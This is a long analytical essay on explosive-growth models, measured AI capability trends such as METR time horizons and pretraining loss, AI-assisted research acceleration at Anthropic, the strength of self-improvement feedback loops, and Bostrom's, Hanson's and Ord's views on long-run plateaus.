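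These results seem to contradict Jones and Tonetti's, but much of the gap comes from two assumptions. GATE sets σ at about 0.6, twice their value, and lets people whose work is automated move to other tasks. With σ at 0.6, infinitely productive machines for a third of GDP would raise output by almost 90%, even if nobody changed jobs. If workers moved and increased labor on the remaining tasks by half, output would nearly triple. Spread over five years, that is about 23% growth a year, compared with under 4% for Jones and Tonetti's gain of less than 20%. A one-time gain can look like explosive growth if it comes quickly enough, but the acceleration lasts only if more tasks are then automated.

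Potlogea and Ho added three features to slow growth in the model. In their version, investors were unsure how much AI could automate, developers captured only part of the value of their research, and workers couldn't move between tasks. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

The model's description of the present is much less convincing. In its best plan for 2025, the world invests $25 trillion in AI, or 24% of world output, far above the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres. With the first two added features, the share falls only to about 15%. By default the model also predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

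They suggest that real investors may be too cautious, or may know something important that the model leaves out. The second explanation deserves considerable weight. Critics point out that GATE doesn't model the time firms take to adopt new technology, the robots needed for physical work, or firms with the power to restrict output. Others think GATE is too conservative because it doesn't allow AI to improve its own software very rapidly without the whole economy growing too. Potlogea and Ho conclude that near-certainty is unjustified on either side, and GATE supports that conclusion better than it supports any particular growth rate.

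### What would persuade people to invest enough

Hanson (1998) argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that growth depends on how many good investments technology makes possible and how much people will save to pay for them. Explosive growth would require both to rise together.

He mainly argues that a technology can make some investments extraordinarily profitable without speeding up growth much. Few people own the right to a future project, so firms race to be first, and each starts as soon as it expects an ordinary return. The race uses up most of the extra profit. To raise growth a great deal, a technology has to improve the return on the *worst* project investors still fund, so it has to improve almost every kind of investment. He thought free electricity generation wouldn't be enough, because most of what consumers pay for electricity covers delivery.

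In his simplest model, total growth is

x(p − n)/(1 − x),

where p is the rate at which people discount the future, n is population growth, and x is the share of capital used to make more capital, divided by the fraction of the return that investors keep. For 1995 he put p at 3%, n at 1.4% and x at 0.68, which gives growth of 3.4%. With x at 0.95 and the other values unchanged, growth would be about 30%. The formula rises so steeply because investors who keep only part of the gain create further growth for everyone else.

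Hanson estimated that x had risen from 0.13 in 1750 and might approach 1 around 2150. That date relies on four estimates, the first very crude, and is much later than the dates his growth modes suggested. His requirement that the technology be useful almost everywhere is more valuable than the date. AI would have to do more than write software to meet that requirement, but it might if it could also run factories, build houses and do research.

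### Regulation, slow adoption and human preferences

Erdil and Besiroglu took regulation more seriously than most of the other objections they reviewed. Training the largest AI models requires so much computing equipment that governments could find and restrict it. But better software makes a given level of AI cheaper over time, and any country that allowed its use could gain a large economic advantage. They thought governments were more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it. A delay of several decades could still keep it from happening this century.

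They were less worried about physical resources. They estimated that the world could use 1,000 times as much energy and build on 100 times as much land as it does now. Neither limit would stop growth before it became explosive, though permits, mines and power lines could slow it.

Adoption could also take a long time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise US productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years, and by less than 0.53% once he allowed for tasks that are hard to learn. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his assumptions and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Both estimates concern the next decade, and neither shows what would happen if machines could do nearly every job.

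Erdil and Besiroglu argued that even slow adoption might not prevent explosive growth. They thought AI that can do everything would need at most ten orders of magnitude more computing power than AI that first affects the economy. At the pace they expected, developers could close that gap in under forty years. If a few tasks held back everything else until then, automating them would produce a very large gain. They thought AI that people couldn't trust was a greater obstacle. If a quarter of all tasks still needed human supervision, and other tasks could not easily replace them, growth might never become explosive. They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even, while Davidson called it "plausible but far from certain".

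Some parents may always want a human teacher for their children, however good machines become, and sports fans may not care how fast a robot can run. As machine-made goods became cheaper, people would spend more of their income on services they prefer humans to provide, which could hold down measured GDP growth. But few patients care whether a person or a machine discovered their medicine, so this preference would do little to slow research.

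## Whether AI progress is speeding up or levelling off

Jones and Tonetti's slow and fast futures differ mainly in how quickly machines improve, which researchers can already measure for AI, though imperfectly. On the evidence up to early December 2026, AI progress has not levelled off, and by most measures it has sped up at least once since 2023. It is much less certain how large the speed-up was and how much AI's own help with research contributed to it.

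### What the measures count

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long people need for it. Its researchers give models tasks that people have also attempted, then fit the equation

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is a model's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, β determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and σ is a standard S-curve from 0 to 1. The number h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. It can't necessarily work alone for two hours.

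METR's estimates rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They doubled about every seven months up to GPT-4 and every four and a half months after it.

These growth rates seem more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The trend could also be biased if METR's best human testers did the hardest tasks. Those tasks would then take an ordinary expert longer than METR's figures suggest, and horizons would be growing faster than they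 appear to.

The other common measure is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Indexes of this kind use statistical methods from school exams. They give each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the two. In the simplest case, a model has a 50% chance on a question that matches its ability, one more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and another raises it to 88%. These units are equal only by the equation's definition, so a model series that improves "twice as fast" gains twice as many points a year, but not necessarily twice as much useful ability.

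### The jump that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves range from a straight line, through quadratic and exponential curves, to a hyperbola. The paper uses the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth.

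A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the errors over the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

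That looks more like one of Hanson's changes of growth mode than Roodman's hyperbola, because progress moved from one steady rate to a faster steady rate. But Epoch AI could not rule out a curve that keeps accelerating, since several such curves predicted individual measures almost as well as the pair of lines did. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, because nobody fitting curves in mid-2024 could have included a separate line for models that did not exist yet.

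WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models taking the test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Those are the easiest fields for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for solving problems.

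To look beyond such tasks, METR added much longer and more open-ended ones in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Horizons were still growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR's staff asked them to design new tests for AI, none of the results were useful to the staff, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in performance, but nobody has yet tracked performance on judgment tasks for long enough to tell whether the gap is closing.

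There is also reason to expect slower progress on checkable tasks. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computing power. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of that budget, using ten times as much raises the total cost by only 9%, but if it takes half, the same increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. The reasoning is sound, but there was no clear slowdown by November.

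### A fitted ceiling

The strongest claim that AI is already levelling off comes from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), by the Wharton team whose forecast failed almost at once. The paper fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and put the curve's inflection point at 6 June 2025.

METR estimated that the best models of mid-2025 had a time horizon of roughly two hours. The inflection point of the paper's fitted curve lies at half its ceiling, so the ceiling must have been about four hours. The paper is dated 5 February 2026, and later that month METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR had revised its tasks between the two estimates, but that explains at most part of the difference. Even if the later estimate was 2.3 times too high, the horizon was still above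 six hours.

Early data provide little evidence about a ceiling, and this fit had a further weakness. Ge and colleagues minimized errors in the horizon itself, where GPT-2's two seconds count for almost nothing, so a handful of recent models determined the shape of the curve. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where a 50% error counts the same for an early model as for a late one. By Ge and colleagues' measure, the logistic curve's squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential's, but METR had not tried to minimize that kind of error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable.

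Their second model is more interesting. It splits a model's horizon into two parts,

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r),

where b is the ability of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each part follows its own S-curve. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would do so in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

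The paper also proves a theorem about multiplying S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. With three such curves, all three rise at first and their product grows at three times the rate of a single curve. As each curve flattens, the product's growth rate falls to twice that of a single curve, then to the same rate, then to zero. On a logarithmic chart, growth can therefore only slow down, which conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that it sped up when reasoning models arrived. The fitted version avoids this conflict for a while because r starts near zero and adds little.

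Ge and colleagues say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that progress will plateau only if no further breakthrough comes. That position is reasonable, but their two forecasts have now been tested. METR's November results showed horizons still growing exponentially four months after the second forecast was due to fall behind the exponential. Four months is a short time, but what happened to the base models, which in their fit had already started to flatten, is stronger evidence against the forecasts.

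### Base models improve again

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage they call pretraining. The standard score for this is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "I really like" and continues with "chocolate". The loss for that prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "chocolate". The model's overall loss is the average over many such predictions, so lower is better. A fall of 0.1 means the model gives the correct next piece about 10% more probability on average.

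OpenAI released its own loss figures on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should share this measure and use it to set common safety standards. Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which analysed the 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had scored these models on code of its own that they had not seen. The analysis found that two straight lines with a break in February 2026 fitted the losses well. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. In terms of probability, the annual improvement rose from about 2% to 17%. Loss normally falls more slowly as models grow, because each equal drop takes a larger multiple of computing power than the one before.

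The ratio is so high partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Some of that flatness may not be real. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, and longer pieces are harder to predict, which could hide an improvement. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen code to test on. If the true earlier rate was 0.05 a year, the speed-up would be threefold. It is safer to conclude that OpenAI's pretraining progress picked up again than that it became seven times as fast.

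Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed with its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) warned that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies tested on different texts, so their levels of loss aren't comparable. Techkoll adds that the figure for OpenAI ranges from about four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

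Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026, although such a sudden improvement in base models should have made benchmark scores jump too. Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. Benchmarks allow long answers, and models differ in how well they use them, for instance by reasoning for thousands of words before committing to a result. Scores therefore depend on both the base model and how well it uses the extra words, while loss depends only on the base model.

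*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes, for example, that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have raised OpenAI's scores while pretraining stood still, and pretraining may then have taken over as gains from reinforcement learning slowed. If so, the index would have risen steadily throughout, as in Kurzweil's chain of technologies. METR offers its note as a hypothesis, and so far only a few models provide evidence on it. But one part of the system did start improving quickly again after Ge and colleagues had estimated that its fastest growth was over.

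### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The broadest claim of acceleration is about a single company. A small METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, up to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its historical rate.

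Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| Statistical range around it (95%) | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
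| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR applies the result only to well-specified tasks and says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not a cause. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

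Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The remaining evidence is mainly the index, which can be read in more than one way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos, a model from early 2026, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than its predecessors, so size alone could explain a jump there.

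The choice between 1.6 and 1.9 matters for Anthropic's rules. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company recognizes a threshold when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that the models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed an early-warning version of the threshold.

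### Three explanations for the faster pace

METR's explanation is that AI now does much of the work of research. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, tried to estimate how much faster this makes people. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) supposes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that nothing else has sped up. Output then rises by

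8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

The estimate changes little if code is a poor substitute for other work. Researchers would then have moved most of their time from coding to the rest of their job, so they would have had to become more than 20 times faster at coding to produce eight times as much code. The bigger doubt is whether all the code is useful. In an earlier METR experiment, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for each task, and correcting for that lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

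Cotra reasons in the other direction, from the doubled pace of progress to how much the researchers' work has sped up. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as software, so if software alone caused the doubling, it had to advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Software research needs experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in human work is the square of the speed-up in software, which Cotra rounds to between 4 and 9. She thinks the speed-up in human work may now be about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries faster.

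The two estimates don't match. Under Cotra's conversion, Kwa's estimate of 2.5 implies that software advances about 1.6 times as fast and overall capabilities only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The mismatch could arise because AI became much more helpful between spring and autumn, or because it speeds up thinking as well as coding. If neither is true, AI caused less of the doubling than METR believes. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, but such reports deserve little trust. Developers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

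Another explanation is that Anthropic got a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this after METR's assessment appeared, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on the LessWrong forum. The rate of ECI growth roughly doubled in 2024, and nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's growth did not accelerate until late 2025, and then by about the same factor. If each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, then AI systems doing research are not needed to explain Anthropic's acceleration, since nobody credits them with OpenAI's.

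This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. OpenAI had already sped up before October 2025, so the earlier pace in that comparison was faster. It is also consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But it can't explain why the loss of base models fell faster in 2026. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, and Kaplan reports that it greatly raised capabilities while barely changing the loss.

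gw (2026) offers a separate explanation for OpenAI's loss in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around March 2026 in similar terms. Averaged from early 2024 to late 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.06 a year, much less than 0.156. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research. Mowshowitz notes that an unreleased OpenAI model already improves on GPT-6.2, so the backlog had not run out by November.

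Late reinforcement learning and delayed pretraining together explain most of the public evidence. But this explanation needs a separate cause for each company, and it would then be a coincidence that both breaks came within about five months of each other, just as AI began to write most of the code. AI-driven research would explain both breaks, but the best evidence for it is in the parts of METR's report that Anthropic removed. A mixture of these causes seems most likely, and the public evidence can't support a figure as precise as 80%.

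### When a self-improvement loop sustains itself

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, the acceleration would not necessarily sustain itself. In July 2026, two METR researchers summarized a paper on this question that they had written with seven other economists. They note that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous growth (METR, 2026). They therefore ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough to keep progress accelerating.

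The idea production function used earlier for the whole economy gives a simple version of the threshold. Let A be the quality of AI software, and suppose that research effort is X·A^k. X is what people and their computers contribute, and k measures how much more research gets done as the software improves. The growth rate of A is then

δ·X^λ·A^(λk − (1−φ)).

Better software raises growth through λk, while harder discoveries lower it through 1 − φ. The strength of the loop is the ratio between them:

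m = λk/(1 − φ).

If m is above 1, growth keeps accelerating even when X stays fixed, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. If m is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate with no increase in people or computers. If m is below 1, progress still depends on growth in X, and the loop multiplies the long-run rate of progress by 1/(1 − m).

| Loop strength m | Long-run growth compared with no loop |
|---|---|
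| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| Above 1 | Keeps accelerating |

The threshold for k depends heavily on how fast ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at 0.8 for chip research, with λ at 1. If AI research were similar, k would only have to exceed 0.2. If it were more like the whole US economy, k would have to exceed 3, based on their estimate.

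### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the terms used here, that puts m between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI's help would raise the long-run pace of progress by only 11 to 25%. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

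Naam's claim, in a heading of his essay, that there are no signs of acceleration is now hard to defend, at least for Anthropic. He wrote it before METR's assessment and before OpenAI published its loss figures. The assessment also allows a rough check on his number. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and the next table shows how strong a loop would have to be to produce that 80% in the long run.

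| Measured pace | Pace due to AI alone | Implied m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 0.07 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 0.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 0.60 |

On METR's main estimate, the loop would need to be a little over twice as strong. None of the figures reaches 1, and Naam's range fits only the lower ones, for which the measured pace is between about 1.15 and 1.3.

The calculation is crude, with errors in both directions. It treats all progress as one quantity, but the loop mainly speeds up software. If software accounts for half of progress, METR's main estimate implies an m of about 0.6. On the other hand, a weak loop can look strong over a single year. If AI tripled research effort once and then stopped improving, progress would jump, then slow towards its old rate as the remaining discoveries got harder. Anthropic's faster pace had lasted only a year when METR measured it, and if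 much of it came from late reinforcement learning, m is lower.

So Naam is probably right that the loop was not sustaining itself in 2026, but a factor of 5 to 10 looks too confident. METR's July note gives another reason for doubt. It lists several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power or experiments, and AI skills that help with algorithms but not with the rest of research. The researchers did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates a very loose first draft, and they think the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

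The strength of the loop can also change. As long as people must choose research directions and judge results, better AI speeds up only part of the work, and k stays small. If AI took over those tasks too, k could rise quickly even if ideas stayed just as hard to find. In METR's November tests, models failed to design a single useful evaluation, which suggests that AI had not yet taken over those tasks.

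Computing power might then become the limit, since thinking faster doesn't make experiments finish sooner. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily a lab can make up for fewer experiments with more thinking, using data on four leading developers from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave conflicting answers, and the data end before AI did much of the research.

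## What a flattening at the top would mean

People would call it a flattening if a shortage of computing power stopped AI from improving within a few years, or if progress continued until it reached the limits of physics. They might also use the word if progress continued but its percentage growth rate fell. These three outcomes would leave people in very different worlds.

### A stall, a ceiling or a fade

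In a stall, progress stops before anyone builds transformative AI, and life stays much as it is. In an explosion that hits a ceiling, AI transforms the world, and growth ends only near technological maturity. In a fade, the economy keeps growing, but its growth rate falls each year.

The table shows the size of an economy that starts at 1 and grows by 3% a year, with growth rates in brackets. In the stall, the growth rate falls steadily to zero over 50 years. In the explosion, it jumps to 30% after ten years, and growth stops when output reaches 3,000 times its starting level, the multiple Forethought estimated for solar power on Earth. In the fade, the economy adds the same amount every year.

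| Year | Stall | Explosion, then ceiling | Fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |
| 25 | 1.8 (1.5%) | 69 (30%) | 1.8 (1.7%) |
| 50 | 2.1 (0%) | 3,000 (0%) | 2.5 (1.2%) |
| 200 | 2.1 (0%) | 3,000 (0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| 1,000 | 2.1 (0%) | 3,000 (0%) | 31 (0.1%) |

By year 50, growth has stopped in both the stall and the explosion, but the economy is about 1,400 times larger in the explosion. In year 25, the economy is almost the same size in the stall and the fade, so people living then would struggle to tell which one they were in.

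A ceiling rules out infinite output, which hardly anyone expects, but not a near singularity. If a hyperbola that starts at 1 and would reach infinity in year 50 bends towards a ceiling of 100 instead, it still reaches 50 soon after year 51. The requirement that matters, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom states in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that rapid growth must last long enough to transform the human condition "before running out of steam". Anyone who cites a ceiling as an argument against a singularity has to show that the ceiling is low.

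*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes what the steep part might look like. It asks readers to imagine all the technology they would expect by 2125, at the pace of the past century, arriving within ten years. Mathematics and computer science would advance fastest, because researchers can make progress there by reasoning or simulation, while drug development would have to wait for trials. If so, fields would also level off at different times. Mathematicians might be running out of important theorems to prove while doctors were still testing the first wave of new medicines.

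### Bostrom's four futures

Bostrom sorts the possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He calls a condition posthuman if it has at least one of several features, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or psychological suffering that has become rare. His "plateau" therefore covers only a stall short of that condition, and an explosion that levels off at the limits of physics would count as posthumanity.

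He thinks a permanent stall is unlikely, partly because of what he calls the technological completion conjecture, which is that unless people effectively stop doing research, they will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Funding decisions affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but a neglected technology gets easier to develop as tools and knowledge improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture would be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried. It doesn't imply that people would use every capability they had.

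Bostrom examines three possible causes of a permanent stall. The first, physical impossibility, is not plausible, because physics seems to allow posthuman conditions. The second is difficulty, which could be a cause, but a long series of manageable steps would only delay progress. To stop it permanently, the systems required would have to be so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. This would also have to be true of every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. The third is that people might choose to stop. That choice would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might itself transform the human condition.

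This is a strong argument about the next ten thousand years, but we can infer little from it about the next hundred. It also leaves out Jones's shrinking population. If research requires people, it would effectively cease as their numbers fell, even though nobody had decided to stop, and the conjecture wouldn't apply.

Recurrent collapse is the least stable of the four futures. For the cycle to continue, something would have to bring down every advanced civilization without ever killing everyone, and no civilization could learn to prevent it. Suppose the cycle has a 1% chance per century of ending, either in extinction or in a breakthrough. It would then have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000.

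The same arithmetic applies to a stall, unless escape becomes less likely over time. If the chance of escape starts at 1% per century and halves every century, the chance of ever escaping is only about 2%. Bostrom's example of a stall that becomes harder to escape is a very stable political system that uses surveillance and population control to preserve itself. A lasting stall would therefore probably have a political cause, even if progress first slowed for technical reasons.

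### Life at technological maturity

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers the best case, in which people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it creates. According to *New Book Summary*, people at technological maturity could modify their own bodies and mental states, though physical and other limits would remain.

*Book Review*, an essay on the Astral Codex Ten blog, explains that most utopias still have problems but handle them better. Goods are still scarce but the government distributes them fairly, and people still get sick but everyone has good free health care. At technological maturity these problems would mostly disappear, and no practical purpose would require human effort, a condition Bostrom calls "post-instrumentality".

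People would lose more than their jobs. Someone without a job can still exercise to stay healthy or study to understand the world. At technological maturity, a machine could give them that health or understanding directly. The Independent reports that Bostrom thinks the hardest problem comes when even leisure becomes redundant, because brain implants could produce the satisfaction without the activity.

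Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists some of the sources of purpose that Nick Bostrom considers in *Deep Utopia*. People could try to make the universe more interesting, honour the traditions of their elders, or receive a "gift of purpose" from a friend who wants them, personally, to do something. The last seems the most robust, because a machine can't fulfil a request that a particular person do something. The article criticises the book for considering only humans. It argues that people able to redesign themselves would want to change, and that most inhabitants of such a world would be new kinds of minds, many of them not biological.

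That objection affects each mind's share of wealth as well as the question of meaning. New kinds of minds might also reproduce in new ways, and the wealth in Bostrom's picture has to be shared among all the minds that exist.

### Whether the abundance would last

Hanson, who proposed the growth modes, expects most of our distant descendants to be poor. In *This is the Dream Time*, he points out that income per person has risen only because total income has grown faster than population. If total income doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, which seems impossible with the 10^70 atoms in our galaxy. Income growth must therefore slow almost to zero. Population growth would then have to slow too, or income per person would fall until most people lived near subsistence.

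The speed of light makes the problem arise sooner, because it limits how fast a civilization can reach new resources. After it had spread through space for 3,000 years, the resources within its reach would grow by at most 0.1% a year, so a population that kept growing even slightly faster would get poorer.

Birth rates are now falling in most of the world, but Hanson doesn't expect this to last, because some groups, such as the Hutterites, still have many children. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to a group that grows by 2% a year, while the number of other people stays constant. The group will make up half the population after about 465 years. Some children will leave, but that may not be enough to stop the group's growth. If couples have six children each, the group triples every generation, and two-thirds of the children would have to leave to keep its numbers constant.

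Jones's forecast of a shrinking population is compatible with this because the two apply to different periods. Average birth rates will decide what happens over the next century or so. Over thousands of years, differences in birth rates between groups matter more, provided children tend to inherit their parents' preference for large families. Bostrom (2009) partly agrees with Hanson, writing that if human society stayed frozen in its present state, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated".

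Abundance could also give way to subsistence. If people start with 1,000 times a subsistence income and population grows 1% a year faster than the economy, they will reach subsistence after about 700 years. Minds that run on computers could reach it much sooner. Ten doublings multiply a population by about a thousand, and Bostrom suggested in his 2009 paper that copying such a mind might take minutes or hours, so that the supply of computers would limit their numbers.

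Hanson's forecast assumes that people remain free to reproduce "unless strong central controls prevent it", and he expects such controls to become harder to maintain as our descendants spread out and diversify. Bostrom's best case assumes good government. If Hanson is right about reproduction, a good government would have to limit births and copies, or at least stop the fastest-growing groups from taking everyone else's share.

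A commenter on Hanson's essay doubted that reproduction would be free everywhere, since rulers would restrict it wherever it caused them problems. Some creatures might also not want to reproduce. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that everyone would be poor. But fast-growing groups would still spread into any undefended territory, and a government can't easily control colonies when messages take thousands of years to arrive. Any lasting limit would probably have to be in place before the colonists left.

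Hanson thinks these descendants would be "basically happy". They would have adapted to their circumstances and would look back on our age as a strange "dreamtime" when people were rich enough to act on false beliefs without suffering much for it. New discoveries would be rare, and only a few could afford immortality. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written nearly fifteen years later, he admits he hadn't thought much about how hard and painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be. Even if the people at the end were content, many generations before them might suffer.

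### Whether it matters how soon the plateau comes

Faster progress would bring the benefits of a high plateau sooner. But whether bringing all progress forward by a year would make the future better overall depends on what eventually ends humanity, according to Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024).

If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example when the Sun burns out, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final, higher quality. But if progress causes the end, perhaps through a weapon that someone eventually invents, the end also comes a year sooner, so people lose a year and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

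In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord measures the value of the future as the area under a curve, which lets us compare changes in speed with other changes. Suppose each year is worth 1 for the next century, and then humanity spends 900 years on a plateau where each year is worth 10.

| Change | Total value | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,100 | – |
| Plateau starts a year sooner, end date fixed | 9,109 | +9 |
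| Plateau starts and ends a year sooner | 9,099 | −1 |
| Plateau is 10% better | 10,000 | +900 |
| Plateau lasts 10% longer | 10,000 | +900 |

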